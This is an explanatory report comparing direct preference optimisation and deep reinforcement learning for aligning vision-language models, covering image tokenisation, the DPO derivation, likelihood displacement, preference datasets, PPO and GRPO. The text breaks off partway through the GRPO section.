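# Direct preference optimisation and deep reinforcement learning for aligning large vision-language models

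## What vision-language models are and what aligning them involves

A large vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to describe photographs, read documents, solve geometry problems from a diagram and, in some cases, operate software or robots. Developers first train a model on a very large collection of images and text, which gives it most of its knowledge. They then train it further so that it behaves as people want. Researchers call this further training alignment. Its aims include keeping the model from describing objects that are not in the picture, making it safe and helping it reason soundly.

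Researchers mostly align vision-language models with two families of methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the model to recorded comparisons between answers. Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) has the model produce answers during training, scores each one, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers still disagree about which to use, and for what.

### How an image becomes tokens

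A language model represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called an embedding. A picture has to reach the model in the same form. *MS-Resampler* (2026) describes the pipeline that most designs share, in which the image goes through a vision encoder, then a projector, then the language model.

LLaVA, an early open model, is a simple example of this arrangement. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) used an existing encoder, CLIP, which had been trained to match images with their captions. The encoder $g$ turns an image $X_v$ into a grid of feature vectors, $Z_v = g(X_v)$, each covering a small patch. A trainable matrix $W$, the projector, then converts these into $H_v = W Z_v$, a sequence of vectors that are each the same length as a word embedding. The language model receives this sequence alongside the tokens of the question and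 writes its answer one token at a time. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the more recent Qwen 2.5 VL models in much the same way, with each projected patch entering the language model's context like any other token.

Newer projectors also compress visual information. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-layer network that merges each 2×2 block of visual features into one token. *InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reduces the 1,024 visual tokens for each section of an image to 256, and a lighter version of the model reduces them to 64 for sections that hold little of interest. Compression saves computation but limits the visual detail available to the language model. If the encoder and projector stay fixed during alignment, rewarding good answers cannot recover the detail they discard.

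Some developers train a single network from scratch on interleaved images and text instead of combining separate modules. *More Than Seeing* (2026) studies this approach, called native multimodal pretraining. The choice of design has a limited effect on alignment, because both designs give a probability for each possible text given an image, and DPO and deep RL both operate on that probability.

### From pretraining to preferences

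LLaVA's training had two stages. Liu and colleagues first froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the matrix $W$, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, so that image features would fit the embeddings the language model already used. They then trained $W$ and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions and instructions with good answers. Training a model to imitate example answers in this way is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For an image $I$, a question $x$ and an example answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it raises the probability

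$$\pi_\theta(y \mid I, x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid I, x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$.

Qwen3-VL's training follows similar stages at a different scale. Alibaba's Qwen team trained the projector alone on about 67 billion tokens, then the whole model on roughly 2.1 trillion more, with increasingly long inputs. They followed this with SFT on about 1.2 million samples, distillation (training on the outputs of stronger models), and finally deep RL. Deep RL used to be an unusual last stage. In March 2025, Yu, Zhang and colleagues observed in *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* that most multimodal models had gone no further than SFT.

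*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a problem that SFT can leave unsolved. Models were shown an image of a motorcycle parked at the side of a road and asked the gender of the person riding it. Nobody is riding it, but LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman. A second version, which Sun and colleagues had trained with additional human-annotated SFT data, answered that the rider was a man. Both replies read like good answers, but they are hallucinations, meaning statements about an image that the image does not support. After deep RL on human preferences, the model declined to guess and mentioned that the motorcycle was parked, but it still went on to discuss what gender "the rider" might be.

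In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that this happens because SFT has the model clone demonstrations without positive or negative feedback on its own behaviour, which makes it hard to learn exactly where supported description ends and invention begins. The formula above supports their argument. Raising the probability of "no one is riding it" lowers the total probability of all other answers, but the loss does not single out "a woman" as the likely mistake.

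Another cause is errors in the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write LLaVA's examples from captions and object coordinates, without access to the images. Yu and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on VQAv2, a human-labelled set of questions about images, significantly reduced hallucination by itself. Some apparent limits of SFT therefore come from its data. But SFT can also leave a model with expectations that override what the image shows. The Qwen team uses part of its RL stage to correct "strong but flawed knowledge priors" from SFT, with tasks such as counting objects in counter-intuitive scenes and reading difficult clock faces.

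### Preferences, rewards and the objective

Both DPO and deep RL start from the idea that judging answers is often easier than writing ideal ones. In both methods, the policy is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid I, x)$ over answers. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the one that SFT produced. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same image and question, with the preferred answer usually written $y_w$ and the other $y_l$. In the motorcycle example, $y_w$ could be "no one is riding it" and $y_l$ "the rider is a woman".

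Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 such pairs for about $3,000. They asked crowdworkers to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations and to consider helpfulness only when neither answer contained any.

To get from choices to numbers, researchers commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each answer has a hidden reward $r$, and that the probability of a person preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

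$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid I, x) = \frac{e^{r(I,x,y_1)}}{e^{r(I,x,y_1)} + e^{r(I,x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(I,x,y_1) - r(I,x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give even odds. A gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Note that only the gap counts: adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a given image and question changes no preference.

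A reward model is a network $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, that estimates this hidden reward. Developers train it on preference pairs by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(I,x,y_w) - r_\phi(I,x,y_l))$, which pushes the score of the preferred answer above that of the other. They usually build it from the SFT model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number, so it starts out with the same visual weaknesses as the policy it is meant to correct. A rule can also provide the score, for instance by checking the final answer against a known one. Such a verifiable reward requires neither preference pairs nor the Bradley–Terry assumption.

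With a reward in hand, the aim of training is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(I,x)\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid I,x)}\big[r(I,x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid I,x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid I,x)\big].$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out this objective for text, and Sun and colleagues write it with the image included. The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the policy's answers to images and questions drawn from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's answer probabilities move away from the reference model's for the same image and question. In effect, it subtracts $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from each answer's score, so an answer whose probability has doubled loses about $0.69\beta$. The constant $\beta$ sets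 how strongly drift is penalised relative to reward. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring reply.

Every term in the objective is conditioned on the image, but the objective scores and compares only text. It favours using the image only to the extent that the reward depends on whether the answer fits the image.

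The objective cannot be differentiated directly because it involves sampling discrete tokens. RL algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) therefore optimise it by sampling responses and scoring them, while DPO rewrites it algebraically as a loss on preference pairs.

### The comparison in dispute

In a September 2025 survey, *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization*, Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins examine how each approach can align these models with human preferences and values, improve their performance on tasks, and let them adapt in their interactions. They treat the two approaches as alternatives with different drawbacks.

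| Feature | Deep RL | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Need for preference data | Low: rules or existing reward models can supply the score | High: requires explicit preferences or rankings |
| Complexity | High: reward modelling, then policy optimisation | Low: a single supervised stage |
| Stability | Can be unstable; sensitive to reward design and settings | Generally stable |
| Resources | High: sampling, PPO training, running a reward model | Low: no reward model and no PPO |
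| Flexibility | High: can combine several reward signals | Moderate: limited to binary preference pairs |
| Performance | Strong, with fine-grained control of behaviour | Strong; often matches or exceeds deep RL on benchmarks |
| Best use | Complex tasks with custom goals | Large-scale preference tuning where efficiency matters |

This is a judgement from the literature, not an experimental result. Nguyen and colleagues list the studies of each method separately, and those studies differ in base model, data and task, so the performance row cannot isolate what the method contributed. Their examples of successful systems have the same weakness. They name GPT-4V, Gemini 1.5, Claude 3 and DeepSeek-R1 (a text model) for deep RL, and Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-VL for DPO. But a method's use in a leading system is weak evidence of how well it deals with a particular fault. When Yu and colleagues had people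 check GPT-4V's answers for their 2023 RLHF-V study, 45.9% contained obvious hallucinations.

Deep RL needs little preference data only where a rule or a ready-made reward model exists. A developer who has to train a new reward model needs the same kind of pairs as for DPO. The resources row covers computation but not human labour. One of the DPO datasets in the survey took 58 annotators and experts two months.

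Developers take three positions on whether to use DPO or deep RL, and their published recipes often show these positions more clearly than explicit argument does. One position is that DPO suffices. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes only SFT followed by DPO, with the vision encoder frozen in both stages. *OffSeeker* (2026) argues explicitly for this position for agents that carry out research tasks, and trains on about 21,000 preference pairs to avoid the expense of deep RL.

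Others hold that deep RL is needed, and the Qwen team has moved in that direction. Qwen2.5-VL's training ended with DPO, but the Qwen3-VL report, published nine months after the Qwen2.5-VL report, describes deep RL as the final stage. This change doesn't show which method works better, because the two generations also differ in architecture, data and underlying language model.

The remaining option is to use both, as Nguyen and colleagues report of Llama 4. Wang and colleagues train first with a loss that includes DPO's and then with deep RL, reasoning that the first stage takes little compute but limits performance more. The *Ovis2.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes the same order, with DPO updating the entire model and GRPO updating only the language model.

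Papers disagree on whether DPO counts as RL. Wang and colleagues call their first stage "offline RL", meaning that it learns from a fixed record of answers without new trials. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) and *OffSeeker* classify DPO in the same way. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, call it "RL-free", and *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) also presents it as removing the need for RL. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) uses the term "offline alignment algorithm". Each usage has some justification. DPO derives from the objective that RL maximises, and it learns from bad answers as well as good ones. But its computation is close to supervised learning, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, and in its standard form the model generates nothing while it trains.

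Whether to call DPO a form of RL is a question of terminology, but the choice can affect how readers interpret a result. For example, Wang and colleagues write that the core advantage of RL over SFT is its use of negative samples, but DPO shares this advantage. Here, "deep RL" means only methods that sample and score new answers during training, which excludes DPO. The distinction is less clear when developers run DPO in rounds and collect new pairs between them, so this report calls those cases "iterative DPO".

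## The case for direct preference optimisation

DPO and deep RL share an objective, which averages a reward over the policy's own answers. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer with preference pairs can optimise it without a reward model or sampling. Most of DPO's practical advantages and one of its known weaknesses follow from their derivation.

### From the objective to a loss on pairs

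Take a single image $I$ and question $x$. The policy $\pi$ should maximise the average, over its own answers, of the reward minus $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. For any reward function $r$, the best policy is

$$\pi_r(y\mid I,x) = \frac{1}{Z(I,x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid I,x)\,e^{r(I,x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(I,x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid I,x)\,e^{r(I,x,y)/\beta}.$$

Each answer starts from its reference probability and gains or loses according to its reward. The normaliser $Z$ then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To check that no policy does better, solve the first equation for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

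$$\beta \log Z(I,x) \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid I,x)\,\|\,\pi_r(y\mid I,x)\big].$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_r$.

This solution is hard to use directly, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues therefore ran the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

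$$r(I,x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid I,x)} + \beta \log Z(I,x).$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, the preference probability depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair respond to the same image and question, so they have the same $Z$, which cancels in the subtraction. The resulting probability contains no reward model and no sum over answers.

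The last step is to replace the unknown optimal policy with the trainable one, $\pi_\theta$, and to choose the parameters that make the recorded preferences most likely. Rafailov and colleagues wrote the resulting loss for text. Papers on vision-language models, such as *HII-DPO* (2026), add the image to the condition:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid I,x)}.$$

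Here $\rho(y)$ is the log-ratio of answer $y$, and the average is over the preference pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Computing the loss requires four log-probabilities per pair, one for each of the two recorded answers under the policy and under the reference model, so neither model has to generate anything.

The quantity $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ acts as an implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function equals one of this form plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which affects neither the preferences nor the best policy. However, the equivalence with the original objective holds at the exact optimum, when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. On a finite set of pairs, the loss constrains only the difference in implicit reward between the two recorded answers in each pair.

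### A worked example

In the parked motorcycle example, the preferred answer is "no one is riding it" and the rejected one is "the rider is a woman". Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and, after some training, the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is $+2$ for the preferred answer and $-3$ for the rejected one. The policy is now about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to give the preferred answer, and about one twentieth as likely to give the rejected one. The margin is $0.1 \times (2-(-3)) = 0.5$, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.474$. Before training, both log-ratios were 0, so the loss was $\log 2 \approx 0.693$.

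The next gradient update raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight equal to $\sigma$ of the negative margin (times $\beta$). That weight was 0.5 at the start and is now about 0.38. It would be 0.62 for a pair the policy ranked the wrong way round by the same margin, so training concentrates on the pairs the policy gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

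Now suppose the log-ratios are $-4$ and $-9$. The difference is still 5, so the margin stays at 0.5 and the loss at 0.474. But the correct answer is now about 55 times less probable than under the reference model. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026), which applies DPO to microscope slides of tissue, points out that, in general, shifting both log-likelihoods equally leaves the loss unchanged. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and the loss does not determine which. It could go to "the motorcycle is parked" or to "the rider is a man".

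### When the preferred answer loses probability

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this effect likelihood displacement. The average log-probability of the preferred answers falls even as the loss falls. Earlier researchers had noticed it and blamed limited model capacity, the initial SFT phase or interference between training examples, but Razin and colleagues produced it with one prompt and one-word answers. They trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, to prefer "No" to "Never" as a reply to a statement. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to variants such as lower-case "yes".

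The explanation starts with how a language model chooses a token, which it does by comparing an internal vector with a stored vector for each token. DPO moves the internal vector along the difference between the stored vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens. If those two vectors are similar, most of what they have in common cancels. The remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred token and may favour an unrelated or opposite one.

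For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the internal vectors that the model computes along the preferred answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2,$$

and a higher value means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. The researchers trained models on subsets of 512 pairs, selected by score. The higher the score, the more probability the preferred answers lost, while in the lowest-scoring subsets they gained. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect.

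The consequences were most serious for safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two replies to each unsafe prompt in a set, then trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals, so the model was mostly learning to prefer one refusal to another. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training prompts, with similar drops on held-out ones. The refusal rate of a smaller model, Gemma-2B-IT, fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

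The same study tested several remedies. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the preferred answer, prevented the drop. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores (adjusted for length) raised refusal rates further. Using human-labelled replies from a varied set of models avoided displacement altogether. Filtering means discarding most of the data, though, because it worked when the researchers kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes another variant of DPO, TDPO, which regularises the policy more closely by applying a KL penalty at the level of tokens. This might restrain displacement, but Razin and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

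These experiments used text-only models of at most 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is frequently benign. It is less clear how much displacement matters for vision-language models. Many preference pairs for these models are near-copies that differ in a few details, but the edit-distance result means that similar wording alone doesn't establish a risk. Developers can check for displacement by tracking the log-probability of the preferred answers as well as the loss.

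### The practical argument

Supporters of DPO value it mainly because it uses fewer models and doesn't generate new answers during training. RL with PPO does generate them throughout, and it typically uses four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that estimates expected reward. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and the developer can even unload the reference model. The RLHF-V project's code, published as *Towards Trustworthy MLLMs via Behavior Alignment from Fine-grained Correctional Human Feedback* (2023), computes the reference log-probabilities before training begins, and one pass is enough because the recorded answers never change.

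Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as stable and computationally light, and say it needs little tuning. In their tests on text models of up to 6 billion parameters, it beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of generated text, and matched or beat it in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. Later multimodal papers give similar reasons for choosing DPO. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), which trains models to refuse questions they cannot answer while limiting other refusals, describes preference-based optimisation as more stable and efficient than the traditional RL pipeline. *HII-DPO* emphasises how little extra computation it takes.

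Direct preference optimisation saves work in training, but someone still has to generate and label the preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues' recipe begins by sampling two answers per prompt from the reference model. However, developers do this only once, and they can inspect the pairs before training on them and share them. If the pairs come from another model, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the preferred answers, so that the reference model is closer to the data.

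### Early results on images

The first multimodal studies of DPO, in late 2023 and early 2024, differed mainly in how they made the preference pairs. In RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues asked annotators to correct answers instead of ranking them. The annotators rewrote only the hallucinated segments of answers from a model called Muffin, so each pair consisted of a corrected answer ($y_w$) and the original ($y_l$). The answers averaged 64 words, with 2.65 corrected segments. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 16.5% numbers. The study used about 1,400 corrected answers. A larger release in January 2024 contained about 5,700 and included answers from other models.

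Ordinary DPO treats every token of an answer alike. Yu and colleagues modified it to give more weight to the corrected segments. They replaced each answer's log-probability with

$$\frac{1}{|y_u|+\gamma|y_c|}\Big[\sum_{y_i\in y_u}\log p(y_i\mid I,x,y_{<i}) + \gamma\sum_{y_i\in y_c}\log p(y_i\mid I,x,y_{<i})\Big],$$

where $y_u$ are the unchanged tokens, $y_c$ the corrected ones and $\gamma = 5$. Training took less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs.

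People then checked the models' answers to 146 prompts. The share of answers with an object hallucination fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, the 34.8% relative reduction that the paper reports. The share with any hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, but fine-tuning on the VQAv2 question set had already brought it down to 65.1%, so preference training accounts for only part of that drop. The fine-tuning did not reduce object hallucinations, so the improvement there does seem to come from the corrections. The extra weighting contributed little. With plain DPO, 57.5% of answers had any hallucination, and the two-point difference amounts to about three answers.

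*VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) replaced human annotators with GPT-4V. Its dataset has 82,400 instructions, up from 80,258 in an earlier version, *Silkie* (2023). At least four models, drawn at random from a pool of 12, answered each instruction. GPT-4V rated every answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethical considerations. In each pair of answers, the one with the higher average rating became $y_w$. Discarding ties left 399,400 pairs.

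They used these pairs to train Qwen-VL-Chat into a model they named Silkie, in under 20 hours on 16 A100s. Its score rose from 1,439 to 1,540 on the perception part of the MME benchmark, from 362.5 to 397.1 on the cognition part, and from 2.89 to 3.02 on MMHal-Bench, a hallucination test. SFT on GPT-4V's own answers produced a higher perception score, 1,583, but reduced performance on two reasoning benchmarks that DPO improved. When the researchers ignored the ratings and always preferred GPT-4V's answer, the perception score fell to 1,210, partly because the model wrote detailed answers where the question required a fixed format.

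Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, introduced POVID, a method that needs no judge. They took 17,000 examples from LLaVA's instruction data and used the existing answers as $y_w$. For $y_l$, they had GPT-4V insert plausible errors. In a description of two men in a boat, for example, GPT-4V added fishing poles that were not in the picture. In a second stage, they also blurred the image with noise during training and used the model's resulting mistakes as further rejected content. The whole process took about six hours on one A100.

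Zhou and colleagues also used DPO to train the same base model, LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, on other groups' data. This comparison is useful because the model stays the same, and so does the method, apart from POVID's noisy-image stage. The hallucination column gives the share of captions that mention an object not in the image, and LLaVA-Bench measures general answer quality.

| Preference data | How the pairs were made | Captions with a hallucinated object | LLaVA-Bench |
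|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 66.8% | 63.4 |
| VLFeedback | GPT-4V ratings | 56.3% | 62.1 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | Human choices | 54.0% | 63.7 |
| RLHF-V | Human corrections | 44.6% | 65.4 |
| POVID | Deliberately spoiled answers | 31.8% | 68.7 |

With GPT-4V's spoiled answers but no noisy images, the hallucination figure was 39.6%, still lower than with any of the other datasets. So the choice of pairs can matter a great deal even when the algorithm stays the same. But POVID's developers ran this comparison, and Li and colleagues found that POVID lowered LLaVA-1.5's MME perception score from 1,511 to 1,424, although it improved the model's hallucination score. The preferred answers may also contain hallucinations, since they come from LLaVA's machine-written data.

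### Human and machine labels

Machine labels are far cheaper than human ones. Li and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4V's ratings for VLFeedback at $0.004 per instruction, or roughly $330 for the whole dataset, compared with $0.50 per example for the human choices in LLaVA-RLHF. Sun and colleagues' own figures for LLaVA-RLHF imply $0.30 per example, which is still 75 times the cost of rating a VLFeedback instruction. The difference per preference pair is larger still, because each VLFeedback instruction yields nearly five pairs.

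To check GPT-4V's labels, Li and colleagues had people judge 200 of the comparisons. GPT-4V agreed with them 76% of the time, as often as they agreed with one another. On 200 comparisons from the safety subset, the figures were 71% and 69% respectively. This is good evidence that GPT-4V could replace a human annotator on average, but it may have made different mistakes. Some of its wrong labels came from misreading the image. Li and colleagues also warn that it may favour long but inaccurate answers, and they suspect that its view of an answer's helpfulness influenced its rating of faithfulness. If one judge labels the whole dataset, DPO can learn that judge's biases as if they were preferences.

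Human labels have other gaps. Yu and colleagues found that annotators struggled to rank long answers with different strengths and flaws, and that even a clear ranking did not show what the right answer was. Having annotators correct the answers solves both problems, but it is laborious, and RLHF-V's corrections covered only hallucination. Li and colleagues compared 1,400 of these corrections with 1,400 pairs from their own dataset. The human data reduced hallucination but lowered scores on MME cognition and on MM-Vet, a test of combined skills. The machine data improved perception and MM-Vet scores but left hallucination about the same.

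That narrowness reflects the budget more than any limit on what people can judge. *MM-RLHF* later introduced a preference dataset to show that human preferences could improve a wide range of abilities. The paper reports a 19.5% gain in conversation and a 60% improvement in safety for LLaVA-OV-7B, using the developers' own alignment algorithm.

Automatically built pairs can also differ in ways unrelated to quality. *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026) describes this problem in medical reports, where important findings are mixed with clinically irrelevant differences in wording. Plain DPO cannot distinguish the findings from the differences in wording. Segment-level correction largely avoids this by keeping the rest of the text the same, which may explain why 200 of RLHF-V's corrections worked about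 as well as ten times as many ranked pairs. Yu's group has since turned to feedback from open-source models in a successor, RLAIF-V.

### Who uses DPO in 2026

Some complete open models still use DPO as their final training stage. In *AMALIA-VL*, Glória-Silva, Cardeira and colleagues (2026) trained a model for European Portuguese, finishing with DPO on about 300,000 items and updating the vision encoder, projector and language model together. They found no suitable public multimodal preference data, so they made their own. For each prompt, they assembled 32 candidate answers from their model's outputs, some improved with small edits by Gemma4-31B. They first tried open reward models as judges, but these scored European Portuguese inconsistently, so they used Qwen3-30B instead. They avoided a Gemma judge because it might have favoured Gemma's edits. DPO let the team settle on a judge before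 training, whereas deep RL with the same reward models would have faced the inconsistent scores throughout training.

Small, specialised projects use DPO because it is feasible with limited resources. *Towards reliable multimodal disaster severity assessment through preference optimization* (2026) describes training on only 229 preference pairs of structured assessments, based on social media images and text. The researchers froze the vision encoder and projector and trained a small set of added weights in the language model. *S2H-DPO* (2026) applies DPO to questions about several images, citing the method's simplicity.

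Developers of larger general models also use the DPO loss, but often with answers that the model generates during training. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of models from the French company Mistral that can understand images. Its reasoning versions go through SFT, then GRPO, then "online DPO", in which the current policy generates two answers to each prompt and a reward model ranks them. The developers call DPO lightweight and use this last stage to improve conversation and instruction following. They found that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than the offline version and helped prevent answers that never end. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports a similar order. Its 8-billion-parameter model goes from RL to online DPO, while the 70-billion-parameter model gets a round of standard DPO first, which improved its capabilities across the board.

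These two recipes use DPO's loss but give up its advantage of training without sampling. They also provide little direct feedback on images, since Ministral's reward model is text-based and the Apertus preference prompts cover subjects such as code, mathematics, multilingual chat and safety.

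## The case for deep reinforcement learning

Standard DPO learns only from answers that someone has already collected and compared. Deep RL pursues the same objective more directly, by scoring answers that the model produces during training. This takes more computation, but developers can use almost any score, and the score applies to the model's current answers.

### Answering as a series of choices

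In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward. For a vision-language model, each token is an action. The state before token $t$ consists of the image, the question and the answer so far, $s_t = (I, x, y_{<t})$, and the policy gives a probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ to each possible next token. A complete answer is a rollout. The reward usually arrives only after the last token, so the algorithm has to divide the credit or blame among all the tokens in the answer.

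A token's share is its advantage, $\hat{A}_t$, which estimates how much better the outcome was than expected. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write the basic update as

$$\hat{g} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\, \hat{A}_t\big].$$

Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It differentiates only the policy's probabilities and treats the reward as a number, so the reward can come from a neural network, a person or a few lines of code.

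*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a text model for mathematics, points out that SFT fits the same template. SFT takes its tokens from demonstrations and gives each a weight of 1, whereas deep RL takes them from the policy and can give them negative weights.

### PPO

Generating answers is slow, so developers want to make several updates from each batch. Schulman and colleagues found that doing this with the basic formula often caused destructively large changes to the policy, and they designed PPO to prevent such changes.

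Each round begins with rollouts. The current policy, whose parameters are now labelled $\theta_{\text{old}}$, answers a batch of questions, and the reward model scores the answers. Developers of language models usually also subtract a KL penalty at every token, so that the reward for token $t$ of an answer with $T$ tokens is

$$r_t = r_\phi(I,x,y)\,\mathbf{1}[t=T] \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

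The next step is to estimate the advantages. A separate value model $V$ predicts the reward still to come from each state, and PPO compares these predictions with what happened:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Here $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the actual rewards get relative to the value model's predictions. When Sun and colleagues applied PPO to a vision-language model, they set both to 1. The intermediate predictions then cancel, and the advantage is the total reward from token $t$ onwards minus $V(s_t)$.

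In the parked motorcycle example, the value model might predict a reward of 0.5 at the start of the answer, but only 0.1 once the policy has generated "The rider". If the final reward is 0 and we ignore the KL penalty, the tokens up to and including "rider" have an advantage of about −0.5, and the later ones about −0.1. Training therefore discourages the words that introduced the nonexistent rider more strongly than the words that followed.

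The last step is the update itself. PPO maximises

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(w_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(w_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big], \qquad w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

For example, if $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token had probability 0.10 when the policy produced it, the objective stops rising once the new probability goes above 0.12 for a positive advantage, or below 0.08 for a negative one. When an update moves the probability in the wrong direction, the minimum keeps the full loss, so later steps can correct the change.

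Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale on which a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, −0.39 with no clipping or penalty, and 0.74 with the best version of a KL penalty in place of clipping. These were small control networks, but clipping became standard for language models too. However, Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, notes that PPO cannot guarantee that the ratio stays within its clipping range.

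Clipping discourages large changes to the model from a single batch of answers, while the KL penalty discourages drift from the reference model over the whole of training.

### GRPO

The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory. It is also hard to train when the only reward comes at the end of an answer. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, which does without a value model. For each question, the policy produces a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and every token of answer $i$ gets the same advantage:

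$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_G}{\sigma_G},$$

where $\mu_G$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_G$ is the standard deviation of those rewards.

The objective keeps PPO's clipping but moves the KL penalty out of the reward. It first averages over the tokens of each answer, which gives $\ell_i$, and then over the answers in the group:

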